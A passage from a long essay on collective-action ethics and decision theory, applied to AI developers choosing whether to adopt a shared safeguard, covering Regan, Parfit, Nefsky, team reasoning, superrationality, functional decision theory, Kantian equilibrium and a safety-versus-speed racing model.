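A reader of *Co-operative Utilitarianism* raises the more practical worry that if the buttons disappear before the agents have finished identifying one another, cooperative utilitarians will always miss their chance, whereas act utilitarians might get lucky. Chappell accepts the point but thinks it less damaging, since the cooperators lost the better option because of how they decide, not because they chose a worse one over it. In the same discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests keeping act utilitarianism and adding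 obligations for sets of people. On his view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push even if neither of them individually ought to. Chappell replies that only individuals make decisions, so it is unclear what force an obligation on a set has.

When four other developers adopt, the fifth should refuse under Regan's method, because its adoption would add a cost to the group's total and no benefit. When none of the others adopts, what it should do depends on how many of them are willing to cooperate. If only two are, all three willing developers should refuse, because their adoptions would cost 3 and secure nothing. If three are, the four can reach the threshold together and should all adopt. A developer that sees nobody else adopting therefore doesn't yet know what it should do, because its rivals may be willing to cooperate and waiting.

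If all five are willing, they must still settle on one of five equally good plans, each of which leaves out a different developer. Regan thinks people can often choose the same plan by noticing something that makes it stand out. Two people who have to write the same word, "heads" or "tails", without conferring will usually both write "heads". Differences between the agents can also make a plan stand out. If adopting the safeguard would burden one developer far more than the others, that developer is the obvious one to leave out.

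Without such a cue, Regan recommends a slightly worse plan that everyone can recognise. In this game, all five developers could adopt, for a total of 10. He also considers having each agent randomise, but that gains very little here. If each developer adopted with probability 0.98, the expected total would rise only to about 10.04.

### Sets of acts and rescue missions

Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage Nefsky quotes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, someone may have a duty to do an act that benefits nobody by itself because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Under this principle, each of the thousand torturers acts wrongly, even if no single turn of the dial makes the victim's pain worse.

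It also seems to condemn all five developers when none of them adopts, since their refusals together leave everyone worse off. But it is unclear which acts belong to the set. Nefsky asks why a torturer could not reply that his act makes no difference to the pain and so isn't one of the acts that cause it. She reports that Parfit added principles to settle which acts belong, and later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to condemn. A version of this difficulty arises for the developers, because any four of them could have secured the safeguard by acting differently. There are therefore five smallest groups to blame, and each leaves out a different developer.

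Parfit's rescue cases create another problem. He used them, as Kagan used the five rescuers, to argue against giving each helper an equal share of the credit. In the first case, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*, floodwater threatens a hundred trapped miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. I can be one of the four, or I can go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. If I go, a fifth person will take my place. Under equal shares, I would get credit for 25 lives if I joined and ten if I left. But if I join, the ten die and the miners are no better off, so I should save the ten.

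The second case shows the opposite error. Only four people can carry out the rescue of a hundred others, and all four must take part. If I leave, I can save fifty other people, but the hundred will die. Equal shares favour leaving, because my share of the rescue is only 25 lives. But each of the four makes the difference to all hundred lives. More than one person can be responsible for the whole of a result, even though this seems to count the same lives four times. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post on the same error, gives the example of a debate won by two votes out of three, in which the winner and both judges who voted for her each made the difference.

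When four other developers have adopted the safeguard, the fifth is like the unnecessary rescuer. If it can spend the same money and staff time on a precaution that nobody has taken, it should usually do that instead. The sets-of-acts principle seems to favor adopting the safeguard anyway, because the developer's act would then be one of a set that benefits everyone. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Ben Eggleston, who argues that the principle commits Parfit to thinking that mere participation matters, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

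A defender could choose a better set of four adoptions and one useful act elsewhere. That gives the right answer in the miners' case, but only by comparing the results of two sets of acts, and in this example it would have been enough to compare the results with and without one person's contribution. Parfit himself gave up the principle. In a rough 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

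### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks that acts in collective cases can matter because of what they do for the outcome, even when they do not make the difference. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her account. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome if two things are possible when someone performs it:

- the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in that way;
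- the outcome might occur at least partly because enough people do.

For Nefsky, an act is superfluous only if it is already certain that the outcome will occur or that acts of this kind will play no part in it. If neither is certain, the act's potential to help gives a moral reason to perform it. This sense of "superfluous" is narrower than the one used for the five developers.

An act can also be part of the cause without helping. Asker imagines passengers bailing out a leaking ship with buckets. If they bail fast enough, each bucketful is part of what saves the ship. But if infallible pumps would have started just in time anyway, the bucketfuls didn't help, because the ship was never going to sink. If there were no pumps and the result was still in doubt, each bucketful could help even if the ship would have survived without that one.

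On this account, a developer has a reason of this kind to adopt if the others' decisions remain open, but not if it is already certain that four others will adopt or that none will. This usually adds little to the argument from expected difference, because a developer that doesn't know what the others will do normally has some chance of being pivotal. The two approaches give different answers when the four others copy one another and this developer cannot influence them. Both conditions hold, since the safeguard might succeed because enough developers adopt or fail because too few do. Yet this developer has no chance of being pivotal, and it is hard to see how its adoption could help.

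The published objections are more general. Asker derives three standards from Nefsky's own criticisms of other views and argues that the helping account fails all of them. A solution should identify reasons that minor conveniences don't easily outweigh, it should do so in all the relevant cases, and the reasons should connect properly to the acts in question. The account's conditions do leave weight open, because they establish when there is a reason to help but not how strong it is. A company deciding whether to bear a large cost needs to know both. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) goes further, arguing that the account gives problematic results in some cases and that, even where we do have a reason to act, it can't be the one Nefsky describes.

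### Fairness and the cost of the safeguard

The usual objection to dodging a subway fare is that it is unfair to ride for free when the service exists only because others pay, even though a few dollars will not affect it. The philosopher Garrett Cullity develops this idea into an account in which a group has an obligation to produce a benefit or prevent a harm, and it is unfair for some members to leave their part of the work to the others.

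The fairness objection is clearest when four developers have adopted, because they can complain that the fifth is free riding. The fifth could meet this complaint by sharing the cost instead of adopting. If it adopted, each developer would have a net gain of 2. If it instead paid each of the four adopters 0.2, each of the five would bear 0.8 of the total cost of 4 and have a net gain of 2.2. Everyone would be better off, and nobody would be free riding. Fairness therefore gives the fifth developer a reason to share the cost, and a reason to adopt only if it has no better way of doing so. In practice, it might pay for testing that all five use, or take on the next joint precaution alone.

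Nefsky objects that fairness can't explain why someone should contribute unless the contribution could do something useful for the outcome. If adding my pint to the water cart would be useless, it is odd to call it my fair share of relieving thirst. She also notes that many collective harms involve no free riding. The person who keeps a pint of water gains nothing from the other donors, whose water goes to the thirsty men. AI developers do benefit from one another's precautions, so the charge of free riding fits them better. But that charge concerns how developers treat one another, so the public's claim to protection needs a different explanation.

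If none of the other four developers adopts, the fifth has no one's sacrifice to exploit, so fairness gives it no reason to adopt alone. If anything, a lone adopter would have a complaint against the other four.

### Taking part in a harm

Other philosophers focus on whom a person acts with. On Christopher Kutz's account, as Nefsky describes it, people act together when each intends to do a part in a common project, and each is then accountable for what the group does. If two people go on a picnic and one ruins a flower bed by putting the blanket on it while the other fetches the drinks, both owe the gardener some response. But the one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, so accountability for a group's harm does not by itself show that a person should have acted differently. Kutz also recognises that many harms involve no common project. Drivers do not set out together to change the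 climate, and AI companies racing against one another do not obviously share a project either.

Nefsky raises a dilemma for accounts like this. Suppose I refuse to add my pint of water because I think it would be useless, and somebody tells me to add it as my part in relieving the men's thirst. If doing my part means helping, the reply assumes that my pint would help, which is what I doubt. If it means only expressing support, I could do my part by holding up a banner instead of giving my water.

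Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren try to avoid the dilemma by dropping the intention requirement. On their view, anyone who adds to the quantity that causes the outcome is a participant, whatever they intend. Nefsky replies with an example in which two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man, and a rescuer swims out to him. The rescuer's body raises the water by a trivial amount, so on this view the rescuer participates in the drowning and has some reason to stay out of the water. She adds that someone could participate by adding a single drop and keeping the rest of the pint. In the same way, a developer could join a safety effort by adopting a low-effort imitation of the safeguard that would protect nobody even if all five developers adopted it.

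When four others adopt, participation gives the fifth developer at most a reason to be associated with them, which it could satisfy with a gesture. When nobody else adopts, there is no beneficial group to join. Wieland and van Oeveren originally also counted merely possible groups. Nefsky objected that a person would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because there would be a stampede if the whole city did the same. Wieland has since dropped the idea.

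Participation seems to matter more when the question is whether to do harm oneself. If one gunman is certain to kill a man, most people think a second gunman still has a reason not to fire at the same moment, even though the man would die anyway. Nefsky is somewhat drawn to this view about the last of the thousand torturers. But because the harm in that case is already settled, she distinguishes this reason from the reason to prevent a harm that can still be avoided.

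An AI developer might refuse to build a dangerous system because it does not want to be one of the companies that brought about a disaster, even if it expects the disaster to happen anyway. That can be a serious reason, but acting on it does not make the people at risk any safer, so a developer that gives this reason should not claim to be reducing the danger. It is also a better reason for declining to build a system than for adopting a safeguard while continuing to build.

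### Asking what "we" should do

In team reasoning, each member of a team asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the others will do?", and then does their part. If Whiff and Poof reason this way, each pushes their button, because both pushing is the best thing they can do together. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed theories of team reasoning partly to explain why real people find choices like this so easy.

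*Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024) collects several papers on the moral version of this idea. In one of them, Anne Schwenkenbecher distinguishes I-mode reasoning, in which people look for the best response to what others do, from we-mode reasoning, in which they choose as members of a group. The two often lead to the same choice when every contribution is crucial. She thinks I-mode reasoning often falls short when no single contribution is crucial, as in voting or cutting carbon emissions.

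Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, in the same collection, object that appeals to a cooperative attitude risk replacing the original problem with an easier one, in which agents can influence one another or count on each other's cooperation. They add that even when people can influence one another, cooperation may not be obligatory once it requires realistic sacrifices.

The theories differ on unreliable partners. In Sugden's version, people should do their part only if they have good reason to think the others are reasoning the same way. Bacharach allows a team to choose a plan knowing that some members may not follow it. Suppose each of the five developers has an independent chance *w* of reasoning as a member of the team, and refuses otherwise. A plan for all the team reasoners to adopt benefits the group on average only if *w* is above about 0.48. Below that, too few developers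 are likely to adopt, so the better plan is for all to refuse.

This can make team reasoning more cautious than individual reasoning. Suppose each of the other four companies will adopt with probability 0.4. A developer that takes this as given and cares about the group's total should adopt, because adopting adds 2.3 to the expected benefits at a cost of 1. But if all five companies adopt with probability 0.4, the expected total is −0.7, so a team that could choose a plan for all of its members would tell them to refuse. The answers differ because the team is also deciding whether the other companies bear the cost of adopting, which the individual developer takes as given.

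If four other developers are certain to adopt, the answer to "What should we do?" is that those four should adopt and the fifth should refuse. If none of the others will adopt, the answer depends on who counts as "we". A developer that includes its four unwilling rivals and does its part in the ideal plan loses 1 and achieves nothing. If it includes only developers that reason as it does, it may be a team of one, in which case it should refuse.

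### Partners who will not cooperate

Chappell raises this point against collective arguments in general. In *Co-operative Utilitarianism* he notes that doing what would be best if everyone played their part can be far from best when they don't. Elsewhere he argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever I do, there is no point in trying to cooperate with them. A moral theory that lets me stop trying is then right on this point, and the fault lies with the people who cause the harm. A theory is flawed only if people who successfully follow it would together bring about a result that the theory counts as bad.

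The objection defeats any view on which a developer should do its part in the ideal plan whatever its rivals do. Team reasoning is such a view if the team includes companies that have refused to join it. So is Parfit's principle in its simple form, since it implies that the fifth refusal is wrong even when the other four would have ruined the result anyway. The argument "What if everyone did that?" fails for the same reason when it is already settled what everyone will do.

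Regan's view survives, because it requires people to find out who is willing to cooperate before they choose a plan. Nefsky's helping account also survives, because it gives no reason to contribute once the outcome is certain. So does fairness, which doesn't require a developer to contribute when all its rivals refuse. The reason not to take part in wrongdoing survives too, though Chappell's test doesn't support it. Someone who refuses to be the second gunman isn't trying to cooperate with the first or to save the victim.

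The objection applies in full only if the rivals are certain to refuse, and a developer usually sees only that they haven't adopted the measure. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. A lone volunteer can't be expected to launch it, but can still offer to help and stand ready. One account of group duties in Campbell and Torpman's collection similarly requires members to be prepared to do their part once they are sufficiently sure that others will.

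Standing ready to adopt matters even when none of the five developers has adopted. Four of them might each be prepared to adopt if three others did, but refuse because they see no one else adopting. They would look exactly like four companies determined not to adopt. If each told the others what it was prepared to do, they could discover that there were enough of them to go ahead.

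## Symmetry arguments for choosing what everyone in the same position should choose

Companies that would adopt a safeguard if enough others did may be unable to tell one another so, or may have no reason to believe what they hear. Symmetry arguments are meant to show how they could coordinate without relying on communication. If several companies are in the same position and reason in the same way, they will reach the same decision, so each can predict what the others will do by working out what it should do itself.

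### Rapoport's argument and superrationality

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made this argument about the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s. Suppose two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Rapoport replied that the players face exactly the same problem, so if it has a rational solution, that solution is the same for both. This rules out the two outcomes in which they choose differently, leaving mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, so he concluded that rational players will cooperate.

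Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, popularised the idea in 1983 under the name *superrationality*. A superrational player tries to maximise its own payoff, like any other player in game theory. But it also assumes that the other players are superrational, and that all superrational players who face the same problem will choose the same strategy.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others at the payoffs above. Each would have got 57 if all had cooperated and 19 if all had defected. The friends did not all reason alike. Six cooperated and fourteen defected, so each cooperator got 15 and each defector 43.

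In the five-developer game, where adopting a safeguard lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and everyone gains 3 if at least four adopt, each developer gets 2 if all five adopt and 0 if none does. A superrational developer therefore adopts. It doesn't have to estimate its chance of being pivotal, because it considers only the cases in which all five make the same choice.

### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore, in *Playing Fair* (1994), objects that the symmetry argument confuses what is likely with what a player can bring about. He accepts that two rational players in a symmetrical game may well choose alike. In the prisoner's dilemma he thinks they will, because both will defect. Outcomes in which they differ then won't happen, but each player could still produce one by choosing differently. A player who compares only the matching outcomes is assuming that the other's choice would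 change with their own. If it did, one person would in effect be choosing for both, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

The objection applies to the developers too. A developer might be certain that all five will do the same thing, but that could mean all five refuse, and if the other four are going to refuse, it loses 1 by adopting. To conclude that it should adopt, it also needs to believe that if it adopted, the others would too.

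The symmetry argument assumes that if one developer adopts a safety measure, the others will too. This might mean that its adoption would lead the others to adopt, which is false when companies decide separately and in secret. Or it might mean that its adoption would be good evidence that the others are adopting, which could easily be true. Binmore thinks only the first meaning is relevant to what a player should do, but some decision theorists think the second is enough to give the developer a reason to adopt.

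### Influence and correlation

For a self-interested developer, adopting is worthwhile if

benefit × (chance of success if I adopt − chance of success if I don't) > cost.

Causal decision theory judges an option by what choosing it would bring about, so it counts only the developer's influence on the outcome. It holds fixed everything the developer can't affect, which may include rivals' decisions. Evidential decision theory judges an option by how likely each outcome is given that one chooses it, so it also counts any correlation between the developer's choice and its rivals' choices. The developer compares the probability of success given that it has adopted with the probability given that it hasn't.

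The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard example on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually find the million. Causal theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival who reasons as you do has the same role as the predictor, since your choice is evidence about what the rival has done.

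The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Suppose that with probability *r* all four of the other developers will do whatever this one does, and that otherwise each adopts independently with probability 0.5. If this developer adopts, the safeguard succeeds for certain when the others match it, and with a chance of 5/16 when they don't, because at least three of the four must then adopt. If it refuses, the safeguard fails when the others match it, and succeeds with a chance of 1/16 when they don't. The difference is

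*r* + (1 − *r*) × (5/16 − 1/16) = 0.25 + 0.75*r*.

Three times this figure exceeds the cost of 1 when *r* is above 1/9. Without correlation, a selfish developer would lose by adopting at these odds, because the expected benefit is 0.75 and the cost is 1. On evidential decision theory, a chance of about 11 per cent that the others will match its choice is enough to make the two options equal.

In causal theory, the figure depends on why the others match this developer. If they watch it and imitate it, its choice influences theirs, and the causal difference is also 0.25 + 0.75*r*. If they only think alike, the difference is 0.25(1 − *r*), because this developer is never pivotal when the other four all do the same thing. Correlation without influence therefore weakens the causal case for adopting, and at these odds a selfish causal reasoner refuses whatever the value of *r*.

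How much correlation evidential theory requires also depends on what the rivals would do if they didn't match:

| Chance that each other developer adopts when it doesn't match | Matching probability above which a selfish evidential reasoner adopts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | none needed |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 |

The required probability never goes above one third in this game, because matching raises the payoff from 0 to 2. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, evidential theory favors cooperating only if a player thinks the other is more than 5/7 likely to make the same choice.

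The other four developers may not all make the same choice as this one. If one rival is certain to match this developer and the other three each adopt with probability 0.5, the chance of success is 0.5 if the developer adopts and zero if it doesn't. The expected gain is 1.5, so a single very similar rival is enough to justify adopting. But if the other three each adopt with probability 0.1, the expected gain is only about 0.08.

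Correlation can also count against adopting. Suppose with probability *s* all four rivals do the opposite of what this developer does, perhaps because they tend to speed up when another developer slows down. The difference becomes 0.25 − 1.25*s*. When *s* is above 0.2, this is negative, so adopting is evidence that the safeguard will fail.

A company usually knows a good deal about its own leanings before it decides, which complicates the evidential argument. Suppose a worrying test result has inclined its staff towards the safeguard. That is some evidence that rivals with similar results are inclined the same way, but the company has this evidence before the board votes, and voting no wouldn't make the rivals any less worried. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imagined itch that people notice before they act on it. If the defence works, *r* in the calculation should include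 only the correlation that remains after the company has taken its own inclinations into account, which might be very little.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a function, a procedure that turns a description of the problem into a choice, and chooses the output that would have the best results. Two computers that run the same program on the same input give the same answer, although neither affects the other. An agent that knows its exact copy faces the same problem should therefore choose as if it were deciding for both, so it cooperates with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

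A defender of the theory can therefore reply to Binmore differently, agreeing that one player's act doesn't cause the other's but denying that it is merely a sign of what the other will do, since both acts come from the same procedure. If *r* is the chance that the four rivals are using the same procedure as this developer, the difference is again 0.25 + 0.75*r*, and adopting is worthwhile if *r* is above 1/9.

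Evidential and functional decision theory can recommend different choices when the companies' decisions are correlated for some reason other than similar decision procedures. If five companies depend on the same few investors, who sometimes press all of them to adopt safeguards, one company's adoption is evidence that the investors have been pressing the others too. Under evidential theory, that evidence is a reason to adopt, unless the company already knows about the pressure. Under functional theory it isn't, because a different decision procedure inside the company wouldn't change what the investors do.

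It is hard to tell when two companies are using the same procedure, though it is easy with copies of a program. Two boards with different shareholders, lawyers and founders might consider the same arguments and still weigh them differently. Functional decision theory has no agreed way of measuring how similar two such processes are, so its *r* is at least as hard to estimate as the evidential one.

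### When the best plan is for somebody to do something different

Hofstadter noticed that everyone can lose out by doing the same thing. In his Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire tells twenty people that if exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person will get a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The twenty aren't allowed to confer. The superrational answer is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives a chance of about 38 per cent that exactly one arrives. If they could agree on a sender, that person would be certain to get the prize.

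The five-developer game has a milder version of this problem. If all five adopt with the same probability *q*, each can expect

3 × (5*q*⁴ − 4*q*⁵) − *q*,

where the bracket is the chance that at least four adopt. The best value of *q* is about 0.98, which is worth about 2.01 to each developer, while the collective optimum of exactly four adopters is worth 2.2 on average. No common probability can achieve that, because any chance of losing one adopter brings some chance of losing two.

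The symmetric plan is also less stable. If the other four developers each adopt with probability 0.98, the fifth can expect about 2.77 by refusing and 1.99 by adopting, so a selfish causal reasoner would refuse. Exactly four adopting is a Nash equilibrium, so causal reasoners can keep to that plan once it is in place. But they have no way to decide which developer refuses, and each would like to be the one that does.

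*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the forum writer loops (2026), shows how decision theories handle a more extreme case. A thousand identical agents can't communicate, and each can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, but volunteers never get anything. The agents can't randomise, so either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none does and they get nothing. None of the three theories recommends volunteering.

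Now suppose each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000. Causal and evidential agents still don't volunteer, because an agent that knows its number can only lose by doing so. In one version of functional theory, an agent chooses a whole policy before taking its own number into account, so it looks for the best rule for turning numbers into choices. The best rules have exactly one volunteer, and since all the agents use the same procedure, they settle on the same rule. An agent that didn't yet know its number could expect about $999,000 from this. If the agents could randomise but had no numbers, their best option would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7 per cent each, and each could expect about $992,000.

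The result depends on every agent breaking the tie between equally good rules in the same way. As loops observes, agents that broke it differently would disagree about who the volunteer was. The solution also ignores fairness, and an agent that already knew its number wouldn't want to commit to the theory if the tie-break went against it.

Symmetry could help five developers choose a rule for adopting a safeguard if they had to choose before knowing how the rule would affect them. It helps less once they know which of them is ahead and which would find the safeguard expensive, as real companies already do. A company that knows it would probably be one of the adopters might agree that the best rule is for four developers to adopt the safeguard and one not to, and then argue for a tie-break that exempts it.

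### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer developed a way of reasoning that doesn't require anyone to believe that others will copy them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only their own action. Roemer's players instead ask whether they would prefer everyone to change in the same way. In a *simple Kantian equilibrium*, all players choose the same action, and each prefers this to everyone choosing any other shared action. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

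Suppose five developers can each spend any amount on shared safety research, and each gets a benefit equal to twice the square root of their total spending. A developer acting alone stops when another unit would bring it less than one unit of benefit, which happens when the total reaches 1. If the five split that equally, each spends 0.2 and has a net gain of 1.8. If each instead chooses the amount it would like all five to spend, each spends 5. The total is then 25, and each developer gets a benefit of 10 and a net gain of 5.

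The Kantian equilibrium is also the collective optimum in this example, but not in the threshold game, because the best plan there gives different developers different actions. Roemer also defined a *multiplicative* equilibrium, in which no player would want everyone's contribution to be scaled up or down by the same factor. This allows contributions to differ in size, which matters when developers differ in size. But a developer that contributes nothing still contributes nothing after scaling, so the definition doesn't identify who should contribute nothing.

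Roemer's players care only about their own payoffs, but they compare outcomes that none of them can produce alone. If each developer spends 5, one that cut its spending by one unit would save 1 and lose only about 0.2 in benefit. It still has a reason not to cut if it regards the choice as joint and trusts the others to do so too. Without that trust, Binmore's objection applies.

### People who are partly Kantian

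Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull made the Kantian motive a matter of degree. In their 2013 two-person model, a person gives weight 1 − κ to the payoff they will actually get and weight κ to the payoff they would get if the other person acted as they do. At κ = 0 the person is selfish, and at κ = 1 they consider only what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

The same weighting can also apply to the five developers. When a developer's adoption isn't pivotal, adopting lowers its actual payoff by 1 but raises the payoff it would get if everyone acted alike from 0 to 2. It therefore adopts if κ is above one third, whether four others have adopted or none has. A strong enough Kantian motive thus leads a developer to make superfluous contributions as well as futile ones.

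If the others each adopt with probability 0.5, the developer adopts when κ is above 1/9. The threshold for the matching probability *r* is the same because κ and *r* are both weights on the case in which everyone acts alike. A selfish evidential reasoner gives that case weight *r* because it thinks the case has probability *r*. A partly Kantian developer gives it weight κ because it cares about the case, even if it is sure the others won't follow. Two such companies could behave identically, but only the evidential reasoner would have to change its mind on learning that its rivals reason differently.

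Alger and Weibull derived their formula by asking which preferences evolution would favour. They found that a type can resist being displaced by others if its κ equals the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type. This explains why people might be partly Kantian, but it doesn't obviously extend to companies, whose rivals are whoever else happens to be building advanced systems.

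Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, combines the Kantian motive with feelings about making a larger or smaller sacrifice than others. The model covers games in which every contribution gives each member of the group the same benefit *B*, with no threshold. Contributing costs *c*, and there are *N* people. A person works out what is right by asking which action would give them the highest payoff if everyone chose it. Three numbers then describe the person's motives. One, γ, is the strength of the Kantian concern. Another, α, is their dislike of sacrificing more than others do, and β is their dislike of sacrificing less. From these it follows that the person contributes if the share of the others who do so is greater than

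[*c*(1 + α) − *B* − γ(*NB* − *c*)] / [*c*(α + β)].

If this threshold is below zero, the person is a committed contributor, who will act even if nobody else does. If it is 1 or more, nothing the others do will persuade them. Anyone in between is a conditional contributor.

Suppose there are five developers, *c* is 1 and *B* is 0.6, so that all would gain if everyone contributed but each would save money by refusing. Let α and β both be 0.4. Each developer's threshold is then 1 − 2.5γ. If the developers' Kantian concerns (γ) are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the first developer contributes unprompted. The second needs more than an eighth of the others to contribute, so it joins after seeing the first, and the remaining three follow one at a time. But if the first developer's γ were 0.39, its threshold would be slightly above zero and nobody would start.

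Alger proves that when nobody is contributing, change can't begin without at least one committed contributor. All the members of a group may agree that contributing is right while none of them does it. This describes fairly well what several AI companies say about slowing down, although Alger's model is about individuals and its parameters have never been estimated for a company.

### Symmetry arguments about AI companies in 2026

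Writers on AI have mostly used symmetry informally. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a fallback plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous systems as fast as they can, to gain time for safety work before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares this plan with a more openly nationalistic case for winning the AI race. He thinks the two differ in tone but are functionally almost the same. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and conclude that we should accelerate.

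Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning to justify speeding up, and most companies probably do think this about themselves. If two of them each speed up by three months, neither gains a lead over the other, and both reach the dangerous systems three months sooner. Speeding up works only if the careless companies don't respond, or if they were already going as fast as they could. Alexander can answer that companies really do differ in how careful they are, so they aren't in the same position and the symmetry argument fails. But a company can't establish that it is more careful merely by believing it, since its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

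Alexander doesn't reject the symmetric solution. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he puts a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He and those who want a company to stop alone disagree about what it should do if both pauses fail. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) starts from a much simpler position, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. That reason applies whether or not anyone else is likely to reason the same way.

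The most explicit appeal to decision theory is a heading in Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November 2026, "Burning Down the Commons Is Also Bad Decision Theory". He summed up the item as "Honor deals". One natural defence from functional theory is that others will offer deals only to an agent whose way of deciding leads it to keep them, so an agent should choose a policy of keeping deals even when it would gain by breaking a particular one. Causal theory can support much the same advice if breaking a deal would damage the agent's reputation. The theories differ over a final deal that an agent could break without anyone finding out.

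A promise to pause together gives companies evidence of what the others will do. Companies that only act as if they had made such a deal must rely on how similarly they think, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. He argues that a promise to pause if others do requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence informed by game theory, and writes, "That is not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on." If he is right, a superrational company is unlikely to have superrational rivals. Companies might still reason alike in more ordinary ways, such as from a shared fear of falling behind, but that would tend to make them all continue.

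### What would show that companies' decisions are correlated

Companies sometimes move in the same direction at about the same time. Mowshowitz's December 2026 newsletter *AI #197* mentions steps that Anthropic had taken on its own towards the AI legislation it wants, and OpenAI's decision to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company). Such moves might come from similar reasoning, from one company responding to another, or from both responding to the same public pressure. Only similar reasoning supports the argument from functional decision theory, while under causal decision theory the only explanation that matters is one company responding to another.

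Timing can help separate these explanations. If a rival adopts a safeguard only after the first company announces it, influence is the more likely explanation. A research summary from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, describes a model in which one company credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, and its competitors also slow down. This gives a causal reasoner a reason to make the commitment, but only if rivals learn of it and believe it.

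Two companies' decisions would be better evidence of shared reasoning if each company decided separately, before it knew about the other's decision. Internal records might show that both had considered the same arguments, given them similar weight and reached the same conclusion. The evidence would be stronger still if both then changed their minds when a new argument appeared, and neither did when only its finances or leadership changed. Outsiders seldom see such records. A company may know something about its rivals from people it has hired, but the engineers who move between companies may think more alike than the executives who make the decisions.

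Counting past decisions is unlikely to settle the matter. At the matching probability of 1/9, all four rivals would make the same choice as this developer one time in six. If their choices were independent and each adopted half the time, they would do so one time in sixteen. Distinguishing these two cases with reasonable confidence would take roughly fifty comparable decisions by the same five companies, far more than the frontier companies have faced. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show whether shared reasoning or shared pressure caused it.

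A company that takes the evidential argument seriously can treat its own reasoning as evidence about its rivals. If it is persuaded to continue because "our rivals will carry on", it has some reason to think its rivals find the same argument persuasive. That makes its prediction about them more likely to be true, though some of them may be continuing only because they expect the company to continue.

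## Game models of AI developers that trade safety against speed

In the five-developer game, a company that refused the safeguard saved its cost and gained nothing else. Real companies may have a second reason to refuse, because skimping on safety can put them ahead of their rivals. Researchers have modeled this trade-off as a game since 2013. In these models, developers care only about their own payoffs, so a developer that is careful acts out of self-interest, not fairness or duty.

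### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

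A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the level of hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

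*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as hostility rises, and it falls as teams join. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose precautions count, so it has less to lose by dropping them.

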